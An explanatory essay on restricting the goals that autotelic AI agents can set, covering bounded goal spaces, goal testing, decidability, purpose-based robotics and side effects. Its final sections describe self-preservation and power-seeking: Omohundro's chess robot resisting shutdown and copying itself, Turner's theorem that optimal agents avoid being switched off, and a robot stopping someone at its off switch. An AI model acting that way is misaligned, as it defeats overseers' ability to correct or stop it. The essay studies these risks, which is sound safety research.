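# Limiting the goals an AI agent can set itself: safety, goal invention and capability

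## What a goal space is and what it means to limit one

An AI agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a robot's workbench, a simulated kitchen or a computer's file system, to achieve a goal. Usually a person sets the goal, either by typing a request or by writing a scoring rule and training the agent to score well. Researchers call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. Its *goal space* is the set of all goals it can represent, and so could choose. Designers can fix that set before the agent starts, or they can let the agent form goals, even whole kinds of goal, that nobody specified. Arguments about how safe such agents are, and how capable they can become, often depend on which of these the designers choose.

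### Goals, tests and the autotelic loop

The idea comes from developmental robotics, which models machines on how children learn. Children explore without anyone rewarding them for it, and pick up skills as they go. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and in the standard version an engineer writes the reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys the agents that combine the two traditions and describes the loop those agents share.

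The agent observes its situation and picks a goal. It then acts for a while using a policy, a function that maps the current situation and goal to the next action. It stores what happened, scores the attempt with its own reward function for that goal, and adjusts the policy to do better next time. It may also revise how it represents goals, how it tests them and which ones it tends to pick. Many of these agents learn more from each attempt by relabelling it in hindsight. If an agent aimed at one outcome and produced another, it treats the attempt as a success at the outcome it produced.

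A goal in this framework is a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of an outcome and R is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For an arm that moves a block, z might be a set of target coordinates, and R might return 1 when the block lies within some small distance of them and 0 otherwise. R matters as much as z, because two agents that both represent their goal as "tidy the table" could pursue quite different ends if they measure success differently.

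Suppose a robot has five objects and four places to put them, and any number of objects can share a place. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible arrangements, and each can be a goal. The representation is a list of five numbers, such as (2, 2, 1, 4, 3), giving the place of each object, and the test compares that list with what the robot's camera shows. A designer could print this whole goal space on a few sheets of paper and strike out whatever looks dangerous. If one object is a heater and another is a can of solvent, 256 of the arrangements put the two in the same place, and the designer can delete those, leaving 768.

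The number of possible goals depends on both what is on the table and how the designers let the robot describe goals. If the robot may leave some objects unspecified ("object 1 in place 2, the rest anywhere"), each object has five options and the total rises to 5⁵ = 3,125. If it may use any condition on the final arrangement, such as "place 3 is empty", then every subset of the 1,024 arrangements is a possible goal, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ goals, or roughly 10³⁰⁸. That list would be too long for anyone to read, but every goal on it concerns only where the five objects end up.

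Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) built an agent close to this example in *Help Me Explore*. It controls a simulated robotic arm facing five blocks. For each of the ten pairs of blocks, it records whether the two are close, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. These thirty yes-or-no values allow 2³⁰ descriptions, about a billion. Most are impossible because two blocks cannot each be above the other, and only about 70,000 are physically reachable. The agent chooses its goals from the configurations it has already come across, so at any moment it has even fewer to choose from.

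If the five-object robot had a language model, it could write its goals as ordinary sentences and judge for itself whether it had met them. It could set out to arrange the objects by price, make them look like a face, or leave the table in a state that will amuse the next visitor. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of this sort, LMA3, which acts in a text-only kitchen. After each attempt, a language model reads the record and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, which become available as goals. The language model also proposes harder goals, each made up of two to four subgoals that the agent has already reached, and decides whether an attempt met a given goal. The resulting goal space is "virtually unbounded" because it includes everything that language can express.

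Newer agents need less machinery to set themselves goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding assistants on a simulated island with some cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. The assistants announced goals in plain English, such as spelling a name in cubes.

### Large, infinite and open

A goal space can be very large and still be bounded by its designers. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) presents XLand, a collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds from DeepMind with a "vast, diverse, and smooth task space". Goals in XLand are logical formulas, and engineers supplied both the predicates, such as being near something, seeing it or holding it, and the things those predicates apply to, such as objects, players and floors. An agent can pursue an enormous number of combinations, but it cannot add a predicate.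 In their survey, Colas and colleagues therefore class XLand with the systems that sample goals from a predefined, bounded space.

A goal space can be infinite and still contain only predictable goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives two deliberately trivial examples: an agent that counts to N, for ever larger N, and an agent that tries to travel at a given speed, which can be any real number up to its maximum. Neither agent runs out of new goals. The paper calls a problem first-order when all its goals come from one goal space, and second-order when a process keeps generating new goal spaces as well as goals within them. Forming a new kind of goal belongs with the second-order problems.

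The meaning of "bounded" varies. When Colas and colleagues introduce LMA3, they reserve the word for things like a list of instructions, and describe the space of all possible images as unbounded though predefined. For safety, it seems more useful to ask whether the designers fixed the goals in the space, however many there are, by a list, a range of values or a restricted grammar. Here, a *bounded goal space* is one whose goals the designers fixed in this way, and *open goal invention* means forming goals or kinds of goal that they did not specify.

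Some cases don't fit that distinction neatly. An engineer who lets an agent adopt any camera picture as a goal has fixed the exact format of its goals without knowing what the pictures will show. Other agents learn their goal space from experience, often by training a generative model on the situations they have met and sampling goals from it. The survey points out that such agents stay within the range of what they have already encountered, a limit their designers did not choose. An agent called IMAGINE goes a little beyond that range by recombining phrases it has learned into descriptions of things it has never seen.

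Even the language-writing robot has a fixed goal space in one sense. English sentences of up to 200 characters form a finite set, which the designers determine by choosing the alphabet and the cap. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, argue that no system is absolutely open-ended, because its architecture, objectives and environment all constrain it. They are interested in agents that are "bounded at the implementation level" but whose behaviour appears unbounded. Their own agent writes itself a task in plain language and then carries it out by running code and reading and writing files, though in practice it favoured tasks common in training data. They are right that every system is bounded, but this gives little assurance of safety. What the sentences will be about, and what will count as fulfilling them, depends on a model's weights and prompt, so no designer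 can list the possibilities and remove the dangerous ones.

### Limits on goals, on scope and on actions

"Limiting an agent's goals" can also mean limiting how far the agent goes in pursuit of one goal. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the word *task* for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded part of space, in limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" clearly doesn't meet this definition. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives a less obvious example of failure, based on the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. The broomstick is told to fill one cauldron by one o'clock, and it scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. If it maximises its expected score, it keeps pouring and floods the workshop, because it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is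 full (its camera might be faulty) and one more bucket always raises the probability slightly. If the rule is instead to carry out some plan with at least a 95% chance of success, the broomstick can stop.

The broomstick's goal space could contain only that one goal, and the goal's scope would still be unlimited. The five-object robot has the same problem if it maximises the probability that its objects are in arrangement (2, 2, 1, 4, 3), because it could go on checking and guarding the table indefinitely. A goal space can also be wide while each goal in it is limited in scope. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope, which can be as varied and ambitious as people like (curing cancer is one of the examples).

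Limits on an agent's actions differ from limits on its goals, and are the kind that organisations deploying agents today are most likely to encounter. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its *autonomy*, which is how far it can decide how to act towards a goal. The goal comes from the user. An organisation can confine an agent to a sandbox or give it read-only access to a database, and these restrictions apply whatever goal the agent is pursuing.

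An agent's range of goals can differ greatly from its range of actions. LMA3 can represent any goal that fits in a sentence, but its kitchen accepts only 143 different actions and each attempt lasts 25 steps. An office assistant with full control of a browser can take many more actions but has only one assigned goal. A limit on goals also can't replace a limit on actions. The designer who deleted the 256 arrangements with solvent beside the heater has stopped the robot from aiming at them, but the robot may still pass through one on its way to a permitted arrangement unless something also restricts how it moves.

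### Who chooses the goals, and when

The source of an agent's goals is separate from the range of goals it can have. In their definition paper, Sigaud and colleagues call a learning agent *extrinsic* if its goals are generated outside it, *autotelic* if the process that generates them is fully internal, and *teachable* if other agents can influence that internal process. A robot that takes orders for one of the 1,024 arrangements is extrinsic. If it picks the arrangement itself, it is autotelic, but its goal space is the same. A chat assistant that attempts whatever users type also gets its goals from outside, but nobody has listed them. In the survey of autotelic agents, an agent counts as autotelic once it selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied the representations, the set of valid goals and the tests.

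In *Help Me Explore*, a simulated partner with a complete map of the possible configurations suggests goals to the block-stacking agent. It starts with a goal at the edge of what the agent has discovered and, if the agent reaches it, suggests a neighbouring goal just beyond. The agent later practises the suggested goals it failed to reach. This changes which of the 70,000 configurations the agent works on, but doesn't add any new ones. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, see such influence as necessary, because an agent that decided what to do entirely on its own would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They suggest that people could influence either the agent's goal representations or the way it samples goals. Fixing the goal space is a strict way to control representations. Influencing sampling is gentler, since it can make a goal rare without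 making it impossible.

It also matters when an agent chooses its own goals, and many autotelic agents do so only while they train. Sigaud and colleagues describe a test, proposed by Cartoni and Baldassarre in 2018, that splits an agent's life into two phases. In a long "intrinsic phase" the agent explores with no outside goals or rewards, and in an "extrinsic phase" the experimenters set it tasks it could not have known about. The five-object robot might practise all 1,024 arrangements overnight and spend the day doing what the warehouse staff ask. It would then have finished with its self-chosen goals before anyone relied on it. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built has no such division, because the task it carries out is the one it writes for itself.

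Designers could therefore let an agent invent goals freely in a simulator, then limit it to a fixed set of goals once it is deployed. The risks differ between the two stages because a bizarre practice goal in a simulator harms nobody directly, although it might leave the agent with an unwanted skill. Even if an experiment shows that inventing goals during training makes an agent more capable, it does not show that the agent must keep inventing them after training.

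### The claims in dispute

The disagreement over goal spaces involves three claims, and each could be true or false without the others. The first is that a bounded goal space is a safety property designers can control, because they choose the set of goals and the agent's goals stay inside it. The second is that an agent free to invent goals will produce ones its designers did not foresee and cannot evaluate. Colas and colleagues come close to this second claim in the survey, writing that the space of possible behaviours might quickly become intractable for the experimenter, though they consider that perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents.

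The remaining claim is that nobody can build the most capable agents without letting them invent goals freely. Developmental researchers lean towards this view. The survey concludes that predefined goal spaces do not solve the problem of acquiring skills through intrinsic motivation, and the LMA3 paper holds that truly open-ended learning requires goal representations that keep changing with the agent's abilities. But some of this is true by definition. The survey's problem requires an agent to start without predefined goals, so an agent with a fixed set fails it however skilled it becomes. Experiments are needed to find out whether such an agent also falls behind on work that people want done.

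If all three claims are true, designers have to give up some safety to get the most capable agents. If capable agents don't need to invent their own goals freely, limiting the goal space reduces capability only a little. If an agent can do as much harm with a fixed set of goals as without one, the limit adds little safety, regardless of how much it reduces capability.

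## Theoretical arguments that a limit on goals makes an agent safer

An agent can only choose a goal that it can represent. If designers leave a dangerous outcome out of the goal space, no curiosity rule, software bug or persuasive user can make the agent's goal selector pick it. The designer of the five-object robot deleted the 256 arrangements that put the solvent beside the heater, so the goal selector now draws from the other 768, and the designer doesn't need to predict which one it will draw.

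### Leaving the search out

Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives a more general version of this argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The article advises AGI designers to prefer "don't run the search" to "make sure the search returns the correct answer". Suppose the robot could still consider all 1,024 arrangements and a separate filter rejected the dangerous ones. The filter would have to recognise the solvent every time, even with its label turned away from the camera. If the robot also earned reward for goals that got through, training would favour dangerous goals the filter missed. Training can't do this if the robot never considers the dangerous arrangements.

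Arbital applies the idea to task-directed AGI, which carries out human orders of limited scope. Such a system needs only enough knowledge and material power for the task at hand, so its designers can try to leave out the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the alternative a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own and would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A task-directed system can also ask its user questions before and during the work. And it is probably easier to describe a safe way to cure cancer than to describe everything people value. Still, Arbital says this approach might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. Another drawback is that the people who give the orders hold a tempting amount of power for as long as the system runs.

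Most of these advantages come from the scope of each order and from people giving it. In a discussion on the same page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how much safety the human orders add. He imagined changing a safe task-directed system so that it usually predicts what a person would order and does that. He argued that the new system should fail catastrophically only if it predicts badly or if the original would have failed too, and he expected most bad predictions to be harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, replied that a powerful search for plans people would approve of might find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. He thought it could be much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito than to predict what people would think of the long-term consequences.

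Limiting an agent's goals would avoid some of the harm it could do by misjudging what its user wants. If a robot can only aim for 768 arrangements, guessing the wrong one does no harm, provided that all 768 are harmless.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* gives the site's most detailed example of leaving something out: an AI that understands materials and machines very well but can model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The page describes this as a limit on models, but it also limits goals, because an agent with no model of its programmers' beliefs can't adopt the goal of changing them. The restriction should stop the AI from manipulating its programmers, reasoning about distant superintelligences, and simulating people in such detail that the simulations might themselves be people. It should also make self-improvement somewhat harder.

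An AI that is restricted in how it models minds would be hard to build. In one design, the AI may modify itself but must notice whenever a modelling problem is about to involve minds, and switch to an approved model. It would need a test that catches every computation that might be a person, has no loopholes, and still passes enough ordinary computations for the AI to work. It would also have to notice indirect cases, such as a model of something that people affect. In the other design, the AI doesn't improve itself, and people approve each new subject before the AI models it. If it requested one new subject a second, they would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

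Arbital concedes that the restriction is severe, because an AI that can't model minds can't easily learn what people value. Christiano doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability. He also thought that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people, something was deeply wrong with it and would cause trouble some other way.

### Testing every goal

A designer can delete a dangerous goal only if someone has thought of it. A short list also lets people find dangers they did not expect, because they can test every goal on it. The robot can attempt all 1,024 arrangements under supervision in about 17 hours, at one minute each, and the designer can then delete any that melt, spill or break something.

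Exhaustive testing becomes impractical once the order of goals matters. One arrangement could put the heater in place 3 and leave the surface hot, and the next could put the solvent there. Both are among the 768 permitted arrangements because neither puts the heater and solvent together. Ruling out all such problems in runs of three goals would require testing 1,024³ sequences, or about 1.07 billion. At three minutes each, that would take more than 6,000 years. Deleting the 256 arrangements before testing would still leave 453 million sequences, which is less than half as many but still far too many to test.

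The designer could test a random sample instead. If a fraction p of the sequences is harmful, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.001. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of sequences are harmful. With 1.07 billion sequences, that could still include about a million harmful ones. To lower the bound to a single sequence, the designer would need about 3.2 billion random tests, three times as many as it takes to test every sequence once.

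The 0.1% figure also applies only if the robot chooses sequences at random, as the testers did. Autotelic agents often favour goals that are new to them or that they are getting better at. Such an agent could keep returning to the small part of the goal space where most of the harmful sequences lie. Designers can reduce the problem by making goals independent of one another, for instance by having the robot return to a standard arrangement and wait for the heater to cool before each new goal. They can then learn much more about sequences from tests of single goals.

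Even testing every goal individually leaves much of the robot's behaviour unchecked. Attempting each arrangement from one starting position doesn't show what the robot does from the others. Testing every start with every goal would take 1,024² attempts, or about two years at a minute each. The five numbers that describe an arrangement also omit whether the can is open, whether the heater is on and whether somebody's hand is on the table. The robot's own success test checks only where the objects end up, so it can't detect harm done on the way to a permitted goal.

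*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which an agent reaches and then sets aside, from invariant goals, which are constraints it must maintain the whole time. A car's destination is a transient goal, and not colliding with anything is an invariant one. All 1,024 arrangements are transient goals, and deleting some of them does not give the robot the invariant goal of keeping solvent and heater apart.

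### When goals are programs

Some agents have goals that another program writes as code, so there is no fixed list of goals to test. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. One language model reads the current goals and suggests what to try next, and another writes the suggestion as a reward function in Python. The system trains a new agent on each function and keeps the goal if that agent scores higher on it than both random behaviour and every other agent.

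The system checks each new function's syntax and runs it in a sandbox. If the function fails, the model gets up to three more attempts. This screening catches code that crashes, but it doesn't establish what the code rewards. Little is at stake in *Habitats*, where the agents move cards around or control simulated bodies, but the same screening would reveal very little about the goals of a warehouse robot.

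Rice's theorem (1953) limits how much better a checker could be. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether what it computes has a given *non-trivial* property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any given goal program ever rewards the robot for putting the solvent beside the heater. For any program M, we can write a goal program that first runs M to the end and then rewards putting the solvent there. This goal program gives the reward exactly when M finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

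The theorem covers all programs at once, so designers can still prove things about particular programs, or accept only programs simple enough to check. Suppose each goal must be a condition on the final arrangement of the five objects, written in a language in which every program finishes. A checker can then run the condition on all 1,024 arrangements to see which count as success. Nobody could list all the possible conditions, but the checker only has to test the ones the robot proposes. A restricted grammar can make this check unnecessary by adding "and the solvent and the heater are in different places" to every goal, so that no goal can count the dangerous arrangement as success.

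Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply this reasoning to whole AI systems. They assume a judge function, which takes a system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether the function would return "true" for all its outputs. But designers can start with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved acceptable, and combine them only in ways that keep the result acceptable. They can build infinitely many systems this way, all provably aligned by the judge function's standard.

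An ordinary neural network that runs once from input to output always finishes, so a computer could in principle try every input. With L bits of input there are 2ᴸ cases. A colour picture of only 64 by 64 pixels has 98,304 bits, which gives about 10²⁹⁵⁹² cases, far too many to try. Melo and colleagues suggest a more practical method, running the judge on each output as it appears and substituting a harmless default whenever the judge rejects one. This method filters the result after the search has run, so it lacks the advantage Arbital attributes to not searching at all.

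An agent runs a network in a loop, which can make its alignment undecidable because the loop may never end. Approving each output separately also doesn't amount to approving the whole run. A hard cap on the number of steps guarantees that the agent stops, which makes its alignment decidable again. Melo and colleagues point out that a system whose alignment is decidable isn't necessarily aligned, and that the same method can produce a provably misaligned system.

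The argument then depends on whether somebody can write the judge that decides which goals are acceptable. For the robot's 1,024 arrangements, this takes one line of code. Nobody knows how to write a judge for a robot whose goal is to leave the table in a state that will amuse the next visitor. This seems to matter more than decidability itself, because a bounded goal space helps mainly by making "acceptable" easy to define.

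In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that limiting an agent to a finite machine does less to make its safety decidable than Melo and colleagues suggest. He accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the computation may take impractically long. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite systems, and an agent that rewrites itself might become any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for a broad class of self-modification rules, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether the next change will preserve safety. He concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

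That conclusion is too strong when designers control which changes the agent can make. The proof assumes a modification rule that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. If every permitted change provably preserves safety, the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that forms new goals only within the grammar that keeps solvent and heater apart can do so indefinitely without any goal requiring it to put them together. There is no such guarantee if the agent writes its own reward programs in unrestricted Python.

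### A list, a grammar or a purpose

A list of outcomes is the easiest limit to inspect, but it fits only one situation. If a sixth object arrives on the robot's table, the list of 1,024 arrangements doesn't include it. A grammar can cover new objects as long as the designers have supplied the right predicates. Some roboticists prefer to specify a purpose more general than either and let the robot find goals that serve it. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) presents the most complete version of this approach.

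In the framework, a *purpose* is what designers or users want from the robot, such as "fruits sorted into different containers". The robot represents it internally as a *desire*. Desires that designers hardwire, such as keeping the battery charged, are called *needs*, and those the robot acquires from its users are called *missions*. Desires don't refer to any particular place, so the fruit-sorting mission might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. Physical situations that satisfy the mission are *state-goals*. The robot discovers these itself, so the designers don't have to list them.

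The user and the robot have different senses, so they need some way to agree on what counts as success. Consider a user who wants some apples in a basket on the table. What she sees can be summed up by two numbers, the count of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. A utility function gives each pair of numbers a value, and the purpose P is the set of pairs whose value isn't zero. The robot does the same with its own sensors and its own summary, which gives a mission M. Write u(s) for the user's summary of a physical state s, and r(s) for the robot's. The two are aligned in a given kitchen if

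{s : u(s) ∈ P} = {s : r(s) ∈ M},

which means that the same physical states satisfy both. Baldassarre and colleagues call this *triangular alignment*, because purpose and desire meet at the same state-goals. A robot that counted the rubbish bin as a container would fail the test, since it would regard pears in the bin as sorted and the user wouldn't.

They allow for partial agreement and distinguish users who want the robot to master every state-goal from users who need only one. For a user who needs only one, their formal condition is that at least one of the robot's state-goals fulfils the purpose and that the robot can reliably achieve it. This is a reasonable measure of usefulness but too weak for safety, because the robot with the rubbish bin meets the condition if it can also sort pears into a bowl.

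Baldassarre and colleagues also describe an imaginary household robot whose user gives it the purpose of visiting people during the day. It also visits them at night, because nothing in its purpose penalizes that. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night. On a night when the robot does both, it scores −9. If desires add up in this way, a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty, so the framework also allows a strict ranking in which safety needs must be fully satisfied before anything else counts. But the user discovered the need for a rule about night visits only after seeing the robot make them. A list of permitted visits would have excluded night visits from the start.

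*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tests one way of using a purpose to direct what a robot learns. A simulated arm had three cubes and two boxes in front of it, and its user told it to learn to manipulate certain objects, such as blue ones. A language model picked out the relevant objects. The arm then began its attempts near one of them and earned extra reward for coming within 15 centimetres of it or lifting it 5 centimetres. It learned to put the relevant cube in a box, which two comparison systems had barely begun to learn, and did somewhat worse with the other cube used in the tests. The purpose made some goals more likely but didn't remove any, so the arm could still have picked up a cube that was dangerous.

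Turning a purpose into something a robot can act on is also error-prone. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system in which language models question the user about the purpose, split it into missions and write a formula for each. The formula is zero when the mission is complete and larger the further the mission is from completion. For a red apple that belongs on the right half of the table, the formula was max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's horizontal position. This formula would also be zero if the apple had rolled off the right-hand edge and the camera could still see it.

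An expert judged the formulas invalid in 6 of 15 attempts at the hardest of three tasks, stacking cylinders by size. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguities that remained after the conversation with the user. Repeated runs gave essentially the same valid formulas when the purpose was fully specified but often gave different ones when it was ambiguous, so disagreement between runs could serve as a warning of ambiguity. The formulas are also short enough to read, so designers who fix only a purpose can still check how the robot has interpreted it.

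### Keeping new goals close to old ones

Designers who want an agent to keep producing new things can't rely on a safety check made at the start. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Position*. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm an observer expects from a product A, given what they have seen up to time t, and let ε be the maximum acceptable harm. A safety check expires if Rₜ(A) ≤ ε for one product but Rₜ(B) > ε for a later product B. In an open-ended system, later products keep getting harder for the observer to predict, so approving A is increasingly weak evidence that later products are safe.

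They suggest constraints that would apply throughout the agent's life. One is to let it explore only within a small distance of behaviour that people already know to be safe. This distance is hard to measure. Suppose object 2 is the solvent and object 3 is the heater. The arrangements (2, 2, 1, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 4, 3) differ in a single number, but the change moves the solvent next to the heater. The agent can also drift if each newly accepted behaviour counts as safe and becomes a starting point for the next. After a hundred small steps, it may be a hundred times the permitted distance from anything people originally tested. Each step therefore needs its own safety check, because being close to the last one doesn't reliably show that it is safe.

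Another proposal is a budget for complexity or novelty, which would limit how much each product may differ from the one before. This should help people keep up with what the agent produces. It is less effective at preventing dangerous goals, because a dangerous goal such as "put the solvent beside the heater" is as simple as the robot's other goals.

Sheth and colleagues also propose rules that the agent must never break, possibly with a language model to judge whether a new plan complies. They concede that such rules can't capture every unsafe behaviour. Writing a rule against putting solvent near heat takes the same foresight as deleting the 256 arrangements, but the rule also covers goals invented later, as long as the judge recognises that they break it. Sheth and colleagues present all of these proposals as research directions and report no experiments on them. They would apply the limits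 more strictly in robotics or medicine than in art or games.

### Limits outside a learned network

If the designers delete a goal from the list, the code that picks goals can't pick it. It is less clear whether the deletion removes anything from the trained network that carries out the goals.

Arbital's account of limited AGI points out that a general system doesn't have separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't set its ability in each separately. It raises a similar doubt about proposals to make an AI unambitious by removing its "drive", which assume that drive is a separate part. The five-object robot has the same problem on a small scale. To reach its 768 permitted arrangements, it must learn to put the solvent in any of the four places, and likewise the heater, so it has all the skills it needs to put both in the same place. Deleting the dangerous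 arrangements from its list of goals doesn't remove that ability, so a corrupted target or a later edit to the list could bring back the dangerous behaviour without any new training.

The other obstacle Arbital describes is that more power and knowledge help with almost any goal. An agent could decide to seek them at many points in its reasoning, and designers would have to prevent this at each one. Leaving "gain power" off the list of goals only stops the agent from choosing power as a goal in itself.

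The network may also have learned to pursue something other than the goals on the list. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what the experimenter ideally wants, the incentives the experimenter builds into training, and the incentives the resulting agents end up with. Its example is evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who want food and sex and use birth control. Designers control which goals they pass to a trained network, but the network's response to a goal depends on what it learned in training. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained agents keep to the goals they were given.

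Developers who deploy agents seem to rely more on limits that don't depend on the network pursuing only the goals on its list. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 15 of 35 participants described constraining an agent's adaptability with predetermined actions, fixed responses or restrictions on its output, while only 5 described constraining the complexity of its goals. Some gave their agents narrowly defined tools or made sure that people could undo the agents' actions.

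## Theoretical arguments that limited goals still permit harmful means

A list of permitted goals limits which outcomes an agent can pursue as ends, but the agent must still find ways to reach them. It may adopt *instrumental subgoals*, such as acquiring a tool or more computing power, which it pursues only because they help with another goal. The agent works these out from information about its surroundings, not from the designers' list, so designers who approve "sort the fruit" also allow whatever the agent finds useful for sorting fruit, unless another rule forbids it.

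An agent limited to a list of goals can also cause harm more simply, through side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise it for that. The robot kicks the card to save a fraction of a second, not to hide it, since the card's position doesn't affect its score. The five-object robot could push a phone off the table for the same reason while working towards any of its 768 permitted arrangements.

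To discourage harmful means, Turner proposes rewarding the agent for its task and subtracting a penalty whenever it changes how well it could do a range of other tasks. A factory robot that smashed a conveyor belt would become worse at every task involving the belt, so it would receive a large penalty even if nobody had mentioned belts. In small simulated worlds, the penalty made agents more careful even when the other tasks were random. The penalty doesn't depend on how many goals the agent can choose from.

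### The instrumental convergence thesis

In his *instrumental convergence thesis* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

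The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued much the same in 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his prediction that without special precautions the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. These behaviors would follow from its goal without anyone programming them, because a robot that is off can't win and one with more computing power wins more often.

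The chess robot's goal space contains only one goal, so designers could hardly restrict it further. But the example assumes that this goal has unlimited scope, like the goal of the broomstick that floods the workshop to make it more certain that its cauldron is full. A robot that only had to play one game with reasonable care would gain much less from a second computer, though it would still need to stay on until the game was over.

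### What the power-seeking theorem counts

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalize part of this argument using a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states in which the next state depends on the agent's action and possibly on chance. A reward function R gives each state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and always acts optimally.

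They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions drawn from some distribution D:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

E stands for the average. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the state it is already in, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either enter outcome A, in which it is switched off for good, or go to a hub, from which it can move to B, C or D and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A's reward averages 1/2. From the hub, the agent can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so the hub gives it more power.

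That result depends on D. If D contained only the reward function that pays for being switched off, A would have the most power possible. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold whatever reward function one starts with. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all the reward functions one can make by shuffling which states get which rewards. If the agent wants exactly one of the four outcomes, shuffling the reward among them produces four goals: A, B, C and D. Three of the four favour the hub. (The full orbit also includes goals that reward the starting point or the hub itself. The agent can't stay in either, so if it cares only about its long-run average reward, these goals don't favour either choice.)

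One option is better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is strictly better for at least as many members as the alternative is. Ties don't count for either option. Suppose the agent dislikes one of the four outcomes and likes the other three equally. If it dislikes A, it should go to the hub. If it dislikes B, C or D, it can do equally well either way. The hub is now strictly better for only one goal in four, but A is strictly better for none, so the hub still meets the definition in this orbit.

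Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state they can't leave, if they could have stayed somewhere else instead. Researchers often model shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most don't resemble the game's score.

The share of goals that favour staying on can be very large. If the hub led to n outcomes instead of three, and the agent wanted exactly one of the n + 1 possible outcomes, then n/(n + 1) of its possible goals would favour the hub. For n = 768, that is 99.9%. The theorem covers only optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, but Turner later extended the argument to many other ways of making decisions. He also showed that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the power at stake.

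### Which goals remain on the list

The share of goals that favour the hub depends on which goals remain, not how few. If designers limit the agent to A and B, one of the two favours the hub, down from three in four. If they limit it to B, C and D, three ordinary tasks, every goal favours staying on. Of the six possible pairs of goals, three include A, and in those one goal favours the hub. In the other three pairs, both do.

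A list of useful tasks will usually resemble B, C and D, because people rarely build a machine whose purpose is to be switched off. Adding A to the list helps only when the agent picks A, since the other goals give it the same reason to stay on as before. If someone reaches for the off switch while the five-object robot is working on any of its 768 permitted arrangements, the robot will do better at its current goal by preventing them. Whether it tries depends on whether it understands what the switch does and can reach it, which the list of goals doesn't control.

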